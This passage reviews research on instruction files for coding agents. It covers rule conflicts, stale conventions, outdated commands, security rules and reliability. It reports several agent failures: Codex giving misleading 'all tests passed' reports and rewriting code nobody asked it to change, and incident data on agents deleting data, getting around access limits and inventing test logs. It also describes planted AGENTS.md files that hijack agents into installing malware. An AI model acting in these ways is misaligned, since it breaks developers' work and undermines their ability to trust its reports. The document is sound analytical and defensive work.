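The clearest case of a conflict comes from *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*. Dhuri, an independent researcher, published the hypotheses and analysis code before running the experiment, then had four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) extend small web services for payments, claims, scheduling and access control. Each service had a three-step task and hidden tests. Claude Code worked on twenty services and the other agents on about twelve. Each agent did the work once with no instruction file, once with a 278-word file of rules for secure code, and once with a neutral file of the same length with no checkable rules.

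These are the average shares of hidden tests that the finished code passed:

| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Only Codex got clearly worse with the rules. On services each agent completed both with and without the rules file, Claude Code lost 1.4 points, OpenCode lost 2.4 and Gemini CLI's score didn't change. Codex passed every test with the neutral file, so something in the rules caused the problem, not the extra text.

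Under one of the rules, any handler that can be retried, such as one for payment calls, had to require an idempotency key from the caller. The payments team wants these keys for its refunds so that a repeated request takes effect only once. The same file contained the instruction "Implement exactly what each task asks".

In one task, the agent was asked to add an endpoint that issues API keys. A client that loses its connection could retry the request and end up with two keys, so the idempotency rule for handlers that can be retried seems to apply. But the task description defined a valid request and didn't mention an idempotency key, so rejecting requests that lack one goes beyond the task. The file's instruction for such cases was to choose the strictest reading consistent with the task and not to invent scope. That doesn't settle it, because requiring an idempotency key is stricter, but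 leaving it out is more consistent with the task.

Codex's code required the key, but Dhuri had written the hidden tests from the task descriptions, so the tests never sent one. The code passed only one of the three tests for that step. Codex added the same requirement in all six services where its score fell. In four of them, none of which handled payments, its code passed fewer than half of the tests. The other three agents mostly kept to the task.

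Whether Codex made a mistake is debatable. Dhuri, who hadn't planned the clash between the two rules, considers Codex's reading defensible. The hidden tests follow Dhuri's looser reading of the idempotency rule. If they had required the key, Codex would have passed and the other agents would have failed. In production, though, developers write other programs to call the endpoint according to its agreed description. A mobile app written to that description wouldn't send the key, so all its requests would fail.

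The rule is good, and a payments team should want something like it for refunds, but it left each agent to decide which handlers the rule covered. Naming the endpoints would have left agents much less to interpret.

### Why the agent's own tests passed

Codex gave little sign that anything was wrong. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but the code failed more than half of the hidden tests. The tests it reported on did pass, including 17 in the API-key step. Codex had written tests for the new endpoints with the same understanding as the code, so those tests sent the idempotency key.

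An agent's own tests can catch errors in how it carried out its plan, but they are unlikely to catch a misunderstanding of the task. Codex's final message for that step stated that the endpoint required a key but not that this went beyond the task, so a developer had to know the task well to see the problem.

The 11 steps amount to about four separate misreadings, because they come from four services and in each one Codex added the requirement in the first step and then built on it. The count also depends on how an agent phrases its reports. Codex declared its work complete in 74 of 108 steps across all conditions and Claude Code in only 18 of 180, so Claude Code had fewer chances to be wrong. Only Dhuri judged what the messages claimed, but the test scores don't depend on those judgments.

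The size of the drop is uncertain because each agent attempted each service only once per condition. The plausible range for Codex's loss is 11 to 53 points. The main application files had only 57 to 123 lines, and each service had 5 to 12 hidden tests, so a single misreading could make half the tests fail. A large project would have many more tests unrelated to idempotency.

The study also could not show that the file helped, because the agents wrote none of the kinds of bugs its rules were meant to prevent, even without the file. Dhuri's automatic checks for those bugs raised 31 warnings, all false alarms. The results show that a reasonable rule can do harm, but not whether a security file does more harm than good on a project where agents do make those mistakes.

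Another part of the study tested whether agents would try to cross security boundaries, such as a forbidden route, while a gate blocked such requests. They tried in 3 of 45 runs without the file and 2 of 45 with it, and all five of those runs used OpenCode. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, neither group was tested without the gate, so we can't tell from the study whether the file changes what agents do when the gate is absent.

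### Conventions the project has abandoned

An outdated convention can affect every new piece of code until somebody corrects it, whereas a rule that conflicts with the task does harm only on tasks where the conflict arises. Suppose a payments service has switched from storing amounts in dollars to storing them in whole cents, but its instruction file still specifies dollars. An agent that follows the file will store 19.99 where the rest of the program uses 1999.

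In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how often agents follow such lines. They built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code consistently used one set of conventions and the instruction file prescribed the opposite, for example `print` where every module used logging. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol had to add a feature to each project, and the request didn't mention conventions. The projects covered 16 kinds of convention, each in both directions (other projects used `print` and prescribed logging), so the models' own preferences couldn't explain the results. Each agent worked on every project twice unchanged and twice with a corrective sentence in the developer's personal instruction file.

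| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the outdated file | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Choices that matched the code, with the corrective sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs in which all tests passed | 100% | 78.8% |
| Runs in which all tests passed, with the corrective sentence | 100% | 100% |

Without the sentence, the two agents together followed the file in 90.1% of choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code followed the file despite detecting the conflict, which it pointed out in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs. One reply said the existing modules violated CLAUDE.md. Making the agent read more of the code would therefore not have helped.

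Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies, and in 20 runs it rewrote the existing code to match the file. Those runs removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. Xu and Wu then restored the original tests, which failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one project, Codex had replaced an enumeration (a fixed set of named values) with plain text constants, so the tests could no longer import it. This is the most damaging behavior in the experiment, because the agent broke working code that the feature request hadn't mentioned.

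Codex was also the agent that applied Dhuri's idempotency rule too widely, running a closely related model, gpt-6.1-sol. Two experiments are too few to establish that Codex takes instruction files more literally than other agents, and neither can separate the model's effect from the harness's. Still, a team that uses Codex has more reason to check its file for rules that are too sweeping.

Zhu and colleagues found that written rules overrode existing code almost every time, but each of their rules included a statement that it took precedence. The lines in Xu and Wu's files had no such statement, and agents still followed them over existing code in nine choices out of ten. The payments team's plain line about string identifiers would therefore probably be enough to override older handlers. The same tendency makes an abandoned convention harmful if it stays in the file.

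Claude Code followed the file less often on two of the 16 kinds of convention, money and configuration, doing so in fewer than half of its choices. This offers little reassurance for a payments service, because *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) found that agents followed a written standard even when it called for dividing money into floating-point numbers, which can't represent most amounts in cents exactly. In 39 trials with two harnesses, the agents followed the standard on every point where it disagreed with the code.

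Mohammadi's team then compared giving agents a wrong standard with giving them none. Agents wrote a series of twelve functions. For ten coding choices, the researchers counted how often the agents used the better of two forms, such as whole cents for money or timestamps with a time zone. The existing code always used the better form.

| What the agent had | Choices of the better form |
|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 100% |
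| No standard, only the code | 33% |
| A standard that prescribed the worse form | 0% |

A wrong standard was clearly worse than none. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but it includes 3,385 choices, and the top and bottom rows each gave the same result in all ten trials. Some of the ten points, such as how to name a function, are matters of style and wouldn't cause a bug.

The simplest remedy is to delete the outdated convention, but the middle row suggests that the agent won't necessarily copy the existing code instead. Zhu's agents copied existing code almost every time, but their task descriptions included an instruction to follow it.

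Outdated documents have caused the same problem in ordinary work. *Codified Context* (2026), a paper on using agents in one complex codebase, reports at least two cases in which such documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent refactoring.

### When the code should outrank the file

Xu and Wu attribute their results to how the instruction file and the code reach the model. AI companies train models to prioritize instructions from the system prompt and the user over text that a tool returns. This protects against prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains text meant to redirect the agent. The harness delivers the instruction file as part of a user message, but the code arrives as tool output when the agent opens a file. A line in the instruction file that no longer matches the code therefore has more authority than the code itself.

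The explanation is plausible but not established. Xu and Wu's main evidence is that the corrective sentence, itself an instruction, reverses the outcome, but that should happen under any theory in which agents follow explicit instructions. Mohammadi's experiment fits the explanation less well. The standard was in a separate document that the tasks apparently told the agents to read, so it probably reached the model as tool output, just like the code, yet it still prevailed. Being told to read the document may have given it the authority of an instruction. Mohammadi and colleagues leave the cause open.

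The corrective sentence told the agent to follow the existing code's conventions whenever they conflict with the documentation, and to list every inconsistency in its final reply. With it, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, Codex stopped rewriting existing modules, and both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs. A developer can add the sentence without knowing which lines are out of date.

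However, the corrective sentence relies on the code being right, and Xu and Wu tested it only in projects where that was true. When a team is partway through changing a convention, the instruction file may be right and the code out of date. If the payments team has just decided on string identifiers and its older handlers still return numbers, the decision is recorded only in the file. An agent given the corrective sentence would probably write a new handler that also returns numbers and mention the conflict in its reply, so somebody would at least learn of it.

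A safety rule should also take precedence over existing code. If the file forbids writing card numbers to the log and three old modules do it anyway, those modules need fixing and the agent shouldn't copy them. The corrective sentence covers "conventions", but an agent might reasonably consider the format of log messages a convention.

Xu and Wu distinguish rules from descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, which the agent should follow whatever it finds in the repository. "We use print for progress messages" describes the code, so the agent can check whether it is still true. They suggest training models to make that check.

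Developers write most conventions as commands, so an agent can't tell from the wording whether "Return identifiers as strings" is a decision about the future or a description of how the code looked two years ago. If the handlers changed after somebody wrote the line, it is probably out of date, but if the line is newer than the handlers, the team probably wants them to change. An agent could look up both dates in the repository's history, although Xu and Wu didn't test whether agents would do so or draw the right conclusion.

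A team can remove the ambiguity by writing "New handlers return identifiers as strings, even though older ones return numbers". That line stays correct during the change, so an agent that compares it with the code finds no contradiction. It might still clash with a developer's corrective sentence, since an agent could treat the older handlers as the convention to follow, but nobody has tested the two together.

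In Xu and Wu's set-up, the sentence was in one developer's personal file, so it would apply to all of that developer's projects but to none of their colleagues' sessions. Two people on the payments team could give their agents the same request and get different identifier formats.

### Commands and locations that no longer exist

When the file contains outdated project facts, the finished code may still be correct, but the agent can waste work or miss a check. For example, if the file names a folder that has moved, the agent gets an error or an empty result and can look for the right folder.

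Such lines seem to be fairly common. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) used an existing documentation checker to search the instruction files of 356 repositories for references to functions, files and other parts of the code that no longer existed. It found at least one in 23.0% of the repositories, although only 1.3% of all the references it could verify were out of date. The true rate could be higher, because the checker missed references that developers added in later edits, or lower, because only 32 of the 50 findings that one of the researchers inspected were clearly genuine. According to Xu and Wu, even OpenAI's repository for its own coding agent, Codex, had an AGENTS.md file that for 24 days included an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

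Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, tested what such lines do. They took three real outdated lines from active open-source projects: a command for running tests, a list of steps for adding a component, and the location of a file. All three had survived later edits of the instruction file, in one case 13 of them. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both in Claude Code, then fixed small bugs with the outdated line in place, with a corrected version and with the line deleted, for a total of 732 runs. The table shows how often agents used the old path:

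| Line | Left outdated | Corrected | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 runs | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents used a line in the instruction file when the task gave them a reason to. Every bug fix in the first project ended with running the tests, so agents used the test command in nearly every run. The bugs in the third project never required the file whose location was listed incorrectly, and no agent looked for it. The agents fixed the bug in almost every run, whatever the state of the line.

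The test command's failure was easy to miss. The folder it named no longer existed, so the test program found no tests and stopped with an error. But the agents had sent the output through `tail`, which keeps only the last few lines, and the shell reported whether `tail` had succeeded. Claude Code therefore didn't mark the call as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests.

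Sonnet usually noticed that the command was outdated and found the current tests within a few steps. It made about 7.8 tool calls per run with the outdated command, compared with 5.8 with the correct one. This difference is tentative because it is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any difference.

A less obvious version of the problem could do more harm. Suppose the payments team splits its test suite, so that `make test` runs only the quick tests and the refund tests need a separate command. The line in the instruction file still works, so the agent runs it, sees real tests pass and has no error to investigate. Mehtiyev's team didn't test a case like this, since all three of their lines named paths that no longer existed.

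Deleting the outdated line worked less well than correcting it. Without the test command, Sonnet again needed about 7.8 calls, because it had to work out how to run the tests. Without the steps for adding a component, agents still guessed the old folder in a quarter of the runs, apparently from how the rest of the code was organized. Together with Mohammadi's results, this suggests correcting an outdated line if possible and deleting it if not.

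The agents rarely helped the maintainers do either. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, only 21 ended with a report that mentioned the problem. None of the reports proposed correcting the line, and no run changed an instruction file. The agents' task was to fix a bug, so these omissions did not violate their instructions. Xu and Wu's agents did reliably report conflicts when the corrective sentence included a request to do so. A similar request might get agents to report outdated paths, though Xu and Wu tested only conventions.

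### Files from people outside the team

An instruction file can come from an attacker or a careless stranger, and the priority agents give these files then becomes a security problem. Training models to distrust tool output protects against hostile text on a web page, but much less against hostile text in an instruction file, because the harness presents that file as instructions from the user.

*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) summarizes a real case that the security company Forever Security reported in October 2026. The company found a planted AGENTS.md in a customer's downloads folder, with instructions for coding agents to install a known malicious software package. Forever Security reported that it stopped the agent before any code ran and that it couldn't determine how the file had got there. In the company's own tests, similar files took control of Codex and Claude Code. The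 headline *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) could give the impression that the attack on the customer succeeded, but it did not.

Harnesses look for instruction files in and around the folder where an agent starts, so the agent may follow instructions that someone else wrote. David recommends never starting an agent in a downloads folder or any other folder the user doesn't control, and treating an instruction file like code that is about to run.

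As a safeguard, Anthropic's Claude Code asks users whether they trust a codebase when they first run it there. It saves the answer for that folder, so the question doesn't replace reviewing later changes to the file. Claude Code also skips the question in non-interactive runs, such as automated checks, where nobody is present to answer. Anthropic says no system is completely immune to attack.

Teams also deliberately adopt other people's instructions, by copying a file or installing a skill from a public collection. Most research on this risk concerns skills, which often include scripts as well as instructions. Malicious skills appear to be rare. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) cites an earlier investigation that tested 98,380 shared skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 600. That rate still matters when a popular collection has many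 thousands of users, and the count includes only the skills that the investigators could confirm as malicious.

A copied skill can also be unsafe by accident. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined all 48,682 skills in the public registry ClawHub for unintentional weaknesses. In 315 of them, a flaw in the skill's own code could let input from the agent run unintended commands. Risky installation instructions were mostly in the documentation, where scanners that check only installers miss them. Agents could rarely trigger the known flaws in the outside software that skills depend on, so warnings about those flaws mattered less than their number suggests.

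The settings that come with instruction files need the same attention. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public repositories that contained several kinds of agent configuration. In 15.4% of them, the configuration either loaded an outside tool without fixing its version or approved a broad range of commands in advance. If the version isn't fixed, a later session may run different software even though nobody on the team has changed a line. Broad approval removes some of the checks that could stop a harmful instruction from running. The study didn't measure whether these settings had led to any damage. It also left out repositories with only an instruction file, so the 15.4% doesn't apply to a team whose only configuration is a short AGENTS.md.

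## What production reliability requires beyond passing tests

An agent can read an accurate instruction file, write a refund endpoint that passes every test and still be unreliable. It might fail at the same task tomorrow. The endpoint might let strangers request refunds, or its code might be so tangled that developers avoid changing it. The agent might also have deleted data while setting up its tests, or reported results for tests it had skipped.

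Each of these problems concerns a different part of production reliability. Experiments on instruction files have measured some parts much better than others:

| Part | What it requires | What experiments on instruction files have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated success | The agent succeeds every time it gets the task | Average success, sometimes over two or three attempts per task |
| Security | Attackers can't misuse the code | A few kinds of bug, mostly in single answers from a model |
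| Maintainability | Colleagues can understand and change the code later | Compliance with conventions, but not what later changes cost |
| Absence of damage | The work breaks or deletes nothing else | Mainly whether agents broke existing code or tried to cross a forbidden boundary |
| Accurate reporting | The agent's messages match what it did | False claims of success in Dhuri's agent study, and whether agents mention outdated lines |

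### Repeated success

Imagine two agents that each succeed in 80% of their attempts. One always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest. The other has an 80% chance on every attempt at every task. A benchmark gives both the same average score, but they behave differently when a team gives them a randomly chosen task five times:

| | Always solves the same 80% of tasks | Solves every task 80% of the time |
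|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on one attempt | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of five successes in a row | 80% | 33% |
| Chance of at least one success in five | 80% | 99.97% |

The 33% is 0.8 to the fifth power, which assumes that the five attempts are independent. For the agent with a fixed set of solvable tasks, the other four attempts at a task always have the same result as the first.

Which agent is more useful depends on the team. A team with good tests can run the inconsistent agent several times and keep a version that passes. Retrying the consistent agent is pointless, but the team can learn which tasks to leave to people.

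Real agents fall somewhere in between. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five runs of an agent using Anthropic's Sonnet on each of 87 tasks. The agent passed 19.3% of the runs. If its chance of passing had been the same on every task, it would have passed almost none of them all five times, but it did so on 12. It passed another 12 in some runs and failed them in others, so half of the tasks that a single-run benchmark might count as solved were not solved reliably. In *AgentLens* (2026), the open model GLM-5.1 passed 15 of 32 scenarios in all five runs, failed one every time and was inconsistent on the other 16. The researchers chose a mid-range model to expose this variation.

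The strongest models also differ in consistency. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in unfamiliar codebases, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks in at least one of five runs but only 9 in all five. GPT-6 Astra solved fewer at least once (36) but more every time (15). The paper recommends Astra to a user who needs a single attempt to be right. However, Opus earned full credit on slightly more of its individual runs (26.6% against 23.4%), so Astra's advantage is predictability. An overall score can entirely hide inconsistency on individual tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 had the least consistent results on individual tasks but the steadiest total from run to run, because its gains and losses cancelled out across the benchmark.

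*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports three numbers for each agent: the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, the average success rate per attempt, and the share solved in all three. The share solved in all three is typically one-third to one-half of the share solved at least once. The main experiments on instruction files report only the average, so it is unknown whether a file makes an agent succeed more consistently.

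An instruction file might make an agent more consistent. An agent that has to discover the local database may find it quickly in one session and waste an hour in the next, while an agent that has read `make db` starts from the same place each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistent outcomes from consistent paths to the outcome and consistent use of resources. There is some evidence that files help with resource use, since the input savings that Lulla and colleagues found came mostly from a few runs that had used very large amounts of input.

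Measuring a small improvement takes many runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point gain in average success on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. In Gloaguen's experiment, which used 138 tasks, the gain from developers' files was 2.4 points.

### Keeping many rules at once

The same arithmetic applies to rules. Suppose an instruction file has twenty rules and the agent follows each one in 97% of sessions. If the failures are independent, the agent follows all twenty in about 54% of sessions (0.97^20).

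The 97% figure alone doesn't determine how many sessions are free of broken rules, because failures may not be independent. At one extreme, they all fall in the same sessions, for instance because the harness didn't load the file. The agent then breaks all twenty rules in 3% of sessions and none in the other 97%. At the other extreme, no session contains more than one failure, so 60% of sessions have a broken rule and 40% have none. The average number of broken rules per session is 0.6 in both cases, as it is when failures are independent.

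| How the failures fall | Sessions with every rule kept |
|---|---|
| All in the same sessions | 97% |
| Independently | 54% |
| Never two in one session | 40% |

Failures seem to cluster. If they were independent, the models in Ding and colleagues' benchmark would have passed every check in fewer than 1% of tasks, but they did so in 10 to 28%. Some tasks are evidently much easier to complete without a violation than others, which fits McMillan's finding that compliance varied far more with the task than with the layout of the instruction file.

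For the same total number of broken conventions, clustering leaves more sessions clean, but each of the remaining sessions has more broken conventions on average. A reviewer who finds one therefore has reason to look for others in the same session.

For a rule that must never fail, the number of sessions matters more than the number of rules. If an agent follows a prohibition in 97% of the sessions where it comes up, and those sessions are independent, it has about a 5% chance of completing a hundred of them without a violation. That rate is acceptable for a convention about log messages, because a reviewer can fix the exceptions, but not for a rule like "Never change the production database."

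### Security instructions

Ordinary tests check what the code should do, so they can miss what an attacker could make it do. For example, a refund endpoint can pass all its tests while accepting requests from anyone. An instruction file seems a natural place to require more care, and there is fairly strong evidence that written requirements can reduce such defects, at least for single answers.

In *Specification Before Generation*, which preceded his study of agents, Dhuri (2026) gave 50 backend tasks to five models. Each model did every task twice, once from the task description alone and once after reading a fixed 267-word text. This "specification frame" casts the model as a senior backend engineer and lists requirements, such as not using floating-point numbers for money, including a time zone in every timestamp, and checking an idempotency key in any handler that can be retried. Dhuri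 published his hypotheses and analysis plan in advance and never regenerated an answer he had received.

Nine small programs then searched the code for the kinds of defect that the frame forbids:

| Model | Defects without the frame | With the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 4 |
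| Total | 148 | 23 |

The reduction in defects was statistically significant for every model. It was largest for defects involving money, which fell from 66 to 8, and idempotency, which fell from 32 to 2. Authentication and access defects fell less, from 19 to 8, perhaps because models already avoid the best-known mistakes there.

Dhuri wrote both the frame and the checks, so the table partly measures whether models comply with his rules. But the checks examine the code itself, so repeating the frame's wording doesn't help a model pass. Bandit, an independent security scanner for Python, also found fewer medium or serious problems in code written with the frame (11, compared with 53 without it).

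The bigger gap is that Dhuri never tested whether the code worked. The frame's idempotency rule is nearly the same as the one that led Codex to reject valid requests in his later agent study. In the single-answer experiment, an endpoint with that fault would have counted as an improvement, because it checks for a key. The counts of 148 and 23 defects therefore reflect the safeguards the frame added but not any valid behavior it broke.

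The experiment also didn't test neutral text of the same length, so some of the benefit might come from any text that prompts more thought. Dhuri points out that extra thought alone wouldn't particularly lead a model to choose decimal arithmetic, for example. He also notes that two tasks already stressed time zones and produced no defects with or without the frame. This is consistent with the frame working by supplying missing requirements, although two tasks are very few. The design also can't separate the effect of the role line from that of the requirements.

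Dhuri gave agents similar rules in an instruction file, but the agents wrote none of the targeted bugs even without the file, so the rules had nothing to improve. This is compatible with the single-answer experiment, in which the frame helped least where the model made the fewest mistakes. Dhuri's agents also had tools to check their work. A payments team could test whether its own agent makes these mistakes before adding rules against them.

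A general reminder takes less effort to write than a list of requirements. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) added one sentence to each of 450 tasks, asking for code that works and is free of plausible vulnerabilities. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, the share of answers that were both correct and secure rose by 15 to 21 points, while the share that worked barely changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved less. Most answers were still insecure with the reminder. The first three models got about half of the tasks on memory safety and file paths right, but did badly when they had to decide which data to withhold or which addresses a server should refuse to contact.

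Those decisions depend on the application. A model can't infer from "be secure" that support staff may see a refund's status but not the customer's card details. The team can write that rule down. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that naming specific weaknesses consistently works better than a general instruction. The largest effect it cites, a 94.5% reduction in vulnerabilities reported by Kharma and colleagues, came from a prompt that included guidance chosen for each task. A standing file also has to cover tasks its writers didn't anticipate, so it will probably reduce vulnerabilities by less.

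Security instructions can also reduce functionality. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) kept its reminders for coding agents simple, partly out of concern that more elaborate ones might make the agents worse at the task. Dhuri cites work by Dai and colleagues in which several techniques for generating secure code cut performance by more than half, often because the model deleted the vulnerable lines and the feature with them. The one-sentence instruction in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* did not reduce functionality, so the trade-off is avoidable, but a team that counts only vulnerabilities won't notice when functionality is lost.

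*SkillShield* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a security policy in the system prompt stops coding agents from carrying out malicious requests, such as running a harmful command. Across six models, the policy reduced the success rate of these attacks from 67.4% to 43.6%. With the policy in place, agents refused only 0.14% of 731 ordinary task descriptions on safety grounds. The study did not check whether the agents completed those tasks or whether their code was secure, and an agent that refuses to write malware can still write an insecure refund endpoint.

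In one of their results, attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time under a fixed-length policy that covered every type of attack, but only 14.5% of the time when a policy of the same length covered just the relevant type. Much of the difference came from condensing the specific advice, since placing the original passages side by side within the same length recovered 59% of it. Shortening an instruction file therefore makes it less effective if general rules replace concrete ones.

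### Code quality in real projects

Experiments end when the agent hands over its work, but the problems caused by poor code appear over months. Agents seem to add to those problems on average. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects that had started using coding agents with similar projects that hadn't. After adoption, warnings from automatic code checks rose by about 18%, and cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by about 39%.

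Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, split these projects by whether the repository contained any configuration for AI tools. Configuration here includes instruction files, tool settings and definitions of specialized agents, but rules files are by far the most common kind. The clearest comparison covers 396 projects for which a coding agent was the first AI tool:

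| Change after adopting an agent | No AI configuration | Some AI configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Automatic warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Duplicated code | +15.4% | +14.2% |
| Commits | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines added | +48.1% | +68.7% |

This is the most encouraging field evidence for instruction files. The researchers advise teams to commit at least a rules file and a coding standard, but they rightly call the result hypothesis-generating.

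The two groups of projects differed before they started using agents. Across the whole sample, projects with configuration had a median of 174 stars and 389 pull requests, compared with 55 and 87 for those without. Comparing each project's change over time removes differences that stay constant, but busy projects may also review agents' work more strictly or pay for better models, which this comparison would not remove. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues could not observe which models the teams used.

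Timing also complicates the comparison. Only 3.8% of the configured projects had their first configuration file before the month they adopted the agent. The rest added one in that month or later, so much of the code in some projects may predate the file. The researchers argue that teams often add rules because quality has already slipped, which would make the files look less useful than they are. The files could also look more useful than they are if teams that keep their projects in good order are more likely to write one.

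The difference between the groups is also less certain than it looks in the table. Both complexity increases are statistically significant, but assuming the estimates are independent, the gap between them is only about 1.3 times its standard error, which could be due to chance. The gap in warnings is even less certain.

Merge rates reflect maintainers' decisions about whether each change is good enough. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) examined pull requests from late 2024 to July 2025. Among the 316 repositories where the files could be dated, 53.5% had an instruction file in force during that period. Repositories differed greatly in how quickly they resolved agents' pull requests and how often they rejected them, but the presence of an instruction file or a policy on AI contributions accounted for less than 2.5% of those differences.

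Instruction files could still have a useful effect. Repositories vary so much in speed that a file could change the typical waiting time by roughly a third and still explain so little of the variation. Russo adjusted for popularity, language, team size and automated testing, among other things, but not for how carefully a team reviews code, and he recorded only whether a file existed. He found no sign that instruction files are a major reason some projects accept agents' work more readily.

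A merge is a poor sign of quality. In Russo's data, more than half of the merges of agent pull requests happened within six minutes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow code, found that the best predictor of a merge was how the repository had treated agents' earlier pull requests. The tests and measurements that came with a fix made no detectable difference to whether it was merged.

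Reverted changes are closer to what a team cares about. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and covered five coding agents. Maintainers reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. The other three agents did not differ from people. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that the last commit to a file before a bug fix came from an AI less often than chance would predict. Neither result compares projects with and without instruction files, so neither shows the effect of the files.

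In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked specific rules against real code. They found 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, such as "never import server code into the client". Existing code already broke 33 of these rules when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. These rules often describe an architecture that the team is still aiming for.

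New violations were rare. Commits with signs of AI help broke a rule 0.29% of the time, compared with 0.16% for other commits, but there were only 14 violations in 7,480 commits, so the difference could be due to chance. The low rates may mean that the rules work, or that few commits come near the boundary they protect. The study didn't include similar projects without these rules, which would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

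Even a comparison between projects that all have instruction files could mislead, because a file's contents also depend on the project. In his census, Zarzycki found that more popular repositories more often had rules on pull requests or AI contributions, and more active ones more often covered version control. If projects with a certain kind of rule had fewer defects, the rule might just be a sign of a larger or busier team.

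One way around this is to follow a single project and remove its rules one at a time. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, recorded 118 agent failures, nearly all within six weeks, in a repository he used every day for job applications, language study and personal administration. He then replayed five of them in copies of the repository, with and without the fix he had added at the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the tasks. In three, the failure didn't return even without the fix. In the fourth, the agent again left a count in the documentation out of date unless an automatic check stopped it.

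With three runs per condition, a failure that happens in one run in ten would usually not appear, so its absence is weak evidence that a rule has become unnecessary. The repository also holds mostly text, not a program with users. Still, the method separates a rule's effect from the habits of the person who wrote it, which none of the larger field studies can do.

In *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026) plan to compare the complexity of agents' code, and the share of commits that fix bugs, after different kinds of edits to instruction files. So far they have published only the study's design. No published study appears to have compared rates of outages, security breaches or reverted changes in production with and without an instruction file.

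### Damage and false reports

The best overview of what goes wrong in everyday use comes from Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* They collected 16,586 problem reports from the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding tools and models, including Claude Code, filtered them with language models and then by hand, and confirmed 547 safety failures. In all of these, the user was trying to do ordinary work. The researchers sorted the failures into 33 types, and one incident could count under several. The most relevant types are these:

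| Part of production reliability | Type of failure | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Leaking passwords or other secrets | 44 |
| | Writing or running insecure code | 41 |
| Maintainability | Poor design or needless complexity | 25 |
| Absence of damage | Deleting data, code or system files without permission | 134 |
| | Getting around access limits | 100 |
| | Breaking the computer's set-up or the deployment process | 24 |
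| Accurate reporting | Claiming to have done something without evidence | 86 |
| | Inventing evidence, such as a test log | 53 |
| | Presenting unverified work as safe or finished | 50 |
| Several parts | Breaking an explicit instruction | 221 |

Al Hasan and Biswas call the unsupported claims "deception" but say the word describes the output, not the model's intent. They rated the severity of 326 of the 547 incidents as high or critical, and 170 involved lost data. More than 65% arose during bug fixing or software setup and configuration, which are routine jobs for a coding agent.

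A passing test suite can miss most of these failures. If the payments agent deletes a colleague's unfinished work and then builds a correct refund endpoint, the endpoint's tests still pass. False reports make the other failures harder to find, because a developer who reads that all tests passed has less reason to look. An invented test log is worse than Codex's misleading reports in Dhuri's agent study, which at least referred to real tests.

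Nobody knows how many sessions the 547 incidents came from, so a team can't use the counts to estimate how likely its agent is to delete something. People are also more likely to report a lost database than a hard-to-read function, which probably explains why maintainability rarely appears among these incidents even though Agarwal and colleagues found rising complexity across many projects.

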